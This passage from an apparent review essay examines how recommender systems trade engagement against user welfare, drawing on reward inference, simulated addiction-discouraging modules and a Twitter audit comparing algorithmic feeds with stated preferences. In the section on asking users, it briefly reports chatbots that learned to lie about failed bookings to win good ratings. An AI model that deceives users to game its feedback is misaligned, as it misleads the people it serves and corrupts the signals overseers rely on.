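All of these are measures of engagement. The live test is impressive engineering, but we would also expect a 7% increase in viewing time if the feed had become harder to stop watching. The researchers trained the reward model for the simulated shopping site on sessions in which users had clicked on more than half of the items, so it isn't surprising that following this model led to more clicks.

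Zhao and colleagues also examined the inferred rewards, which fell over the first ten steps of people's activity. They interpret this as users getting tired. Some actions that people took had low inferred rewards, which the researchers interpret as a mismatch between actions and preferences. But a badly estimated reward model could produce the same patterns. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot evaluate the reward model thoroughly, and they plan large studies with people. A simple first step would be to ask a random sample of viewers on each version of the video feed whether they were glad they had watched.

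The distributional version also improves only slightly on ordinary IRL. With one standard recommender, the activity score for books rose from 2.13 to 3.17 with ordinary IRL and to 3.22 with MTRec. In a few of the other comparisons, ordinary IRL did slightly better.

### A module that discourages long sessions

Designers can decide in advance that very long sessions are bad, instead of inferring how satisfied people are. Livella and colleagues simulate a recommender with two modules. One gets +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when they reject it. The other gets +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use becomes prolonged. Like Carroll and colleagues' penalties on preference shifts, the second module adds an objective that competes with engagement.

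The simulated users choose by combining two estimates of each action's value:

Q = β × (value from planning) + (1 − β) × (value from habit)

Here β is the weight on planning, not the present-bias factor. The habit system learns from rewards as they arrive, much as in other learning models of addiction. The planning system uses a model of what each action leads to. At each step, users can pursue well-being, wait or use social media. A short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have harmful after-effects.

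The researchers varied β and the kind of content available, which was mostly addictive, mostly non-addictive or mixed. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, and classified each 200-step stretch as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain. "Addicted" here means choosing short-term rewards too often compared with the best long-run policy, and isn't a diagnosis.

When the recommender only maximised engagement, most users with mainly addictive content became addicted, while those with mainly non-addictive content gradually left the platform. Adding the discouraging module reduced addiction, but many users stopped using the platform over time. Fewer left when the engagement module learned more slowly. Updating both modules after every interaction gave the most stable balance, and this still worked when the number of content options rose from 4 to 16.

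Livella and colleagues conclude that their design reduces addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement. That would give a company a good reason to adopt it, but the evidence comes entirely from simulations with synthetic users, in which the researchers decided which sessions do harm. The discouraging module couldn't distinguish someone who is stuck in a feed from someone happily watching a long course on statistics. Real users might also respond to discouragement by opening a different app, as some of Allcott and colleagues' participants may have done when they reached their time limits.

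### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Asking people is a more direct way to find out whether they value what a recommender shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

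This design addresses a common criticism of such audits, described in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a later analysis of the same data. An algorithm that shows people more angry posts may simply have learned that they like them. Comparing the algorithm's choices with recent posts from the same accounts controls for whom people follow. But someone might follow an account and still prefer its angriest posts, so the researchers also needed the ratings.

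Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm's selection differed in these ways:

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in posts | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in posts | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards those opponents | −0.17 |
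| Reader's feelings towards their own side | +0.08 |

Readers reported that the algorithm's posts made them happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the posts to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to return. The language model GPT-4 labelled the content of the posts with similar results, so the differences probably don't just reflect how participants read them.

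Participants did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected. Twitter's randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. At least for political content, people's behaviour therefore conflicts with their stated preferences. This is some of the best evidence that the problem exists outside models of tempted users, but it doesn't show that the stated preferences are right and the behaviour is wrong.

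Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the collected posts that each person had rated most highly. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. Someone can sincerely want to see fewer opposing opinions, but a platform that hides them may harm public debate. Inferring individual preferences better wouldn't solve this problem, because the harm falls partly on other people.

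The audit compared posts at a single moment, so it can't show what would happen if people used the third feed for months. A field trial could change what people see, then measure the effects on their engagement and welfare. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes such a study, which used a browser extension to estimate how toxic content affects both. Browser extensions let researchers run these trials without a platform's permission.

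### The case against asking

Although people's stated preferences are informative, platforms don't rank by them alone, partly because people rarely state them. Zhao and colleagues point out that explicit feedback takes mental effort and that interfaces often make it awkward to give. A platform therefore has to predict most of this feedback from behaviour, which brings back many of the difficulties of inference.

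The people who answer may also be unrepresentative of viewers as a whole. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and 700 of them are glad they did. If 1% of the satisfied viewers and 5% of the dissatisfied ones answer a survey, the platform gets 7 positive answers and 15 negative ones. It would conclude that only 32% of viewers were satisfied, when the true figure is 70%. More surveys wouldn't help if the same kinds of people kept answering them. Paying a random sample of viewers to respond would reduce this bias, but doing so for every video would be expensive.

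Even complete, honest answers might describe the person someone would like to be. A viewer may ask for documentaries and then never watch them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of inconsistent choice in online DVD rentals called *Highbrow films gather dust*. Sometimes the viewer is giving in to temptation, and the answer shows what they really want. But the viewer may also overestimate how much they would enjoy documentaries, or give the answer that sounds respectable. A feed full of unwatched documentaries doesn't help them in either case.

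Ratings also become less reliable once a system optimises for them, as when Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to lie about failed bookings. A video recommender has fewer ways to deceive people, but creators could still make their videos more flattering or ask viewers for good ratings.

These objections are stronger against ranking purely by stated preferences than against using them to correct other signals. The surveys that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest would serve as such a correction, and a platform could improve them by choosing users at random and waiting a day before asking some of them. Milli and colleagues use "See less often" similarly, but surveys would include people who never press such buttons. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting people control recommenders in natural language, which allows more specific instructions than a rating does. Someone could ask for less politics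 on weekdays without rating hundreds of posts.

Milli also studies what a system could learn by asking people to compare sets of options instead of single items. If someone would rather have a feed with only essays than one with both essays and angry posts, the angry posts probably tempt them. Watching what they read can't reveal this preference because, like Peysakhovich's dieter, they might resist a temptation but still prefer not to face it.

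There are more than a million possible combinations of 20 kinds of content, but a system wouldn't need to ask about most of them. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, which Milli uses, the value of a combination depends only on the item the person would choose from it and the item that would tempt them most. So the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences approximately grows only slightly faster than the number of kinds of content.

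This result assumes that people correctly foresee how they will behave when tempted. Allcott and colleagues' participants foresaw most, but not all, of their temptation, so comparisons like these might reveal much of what tempts people but would underestimate how strongly it tempts them.
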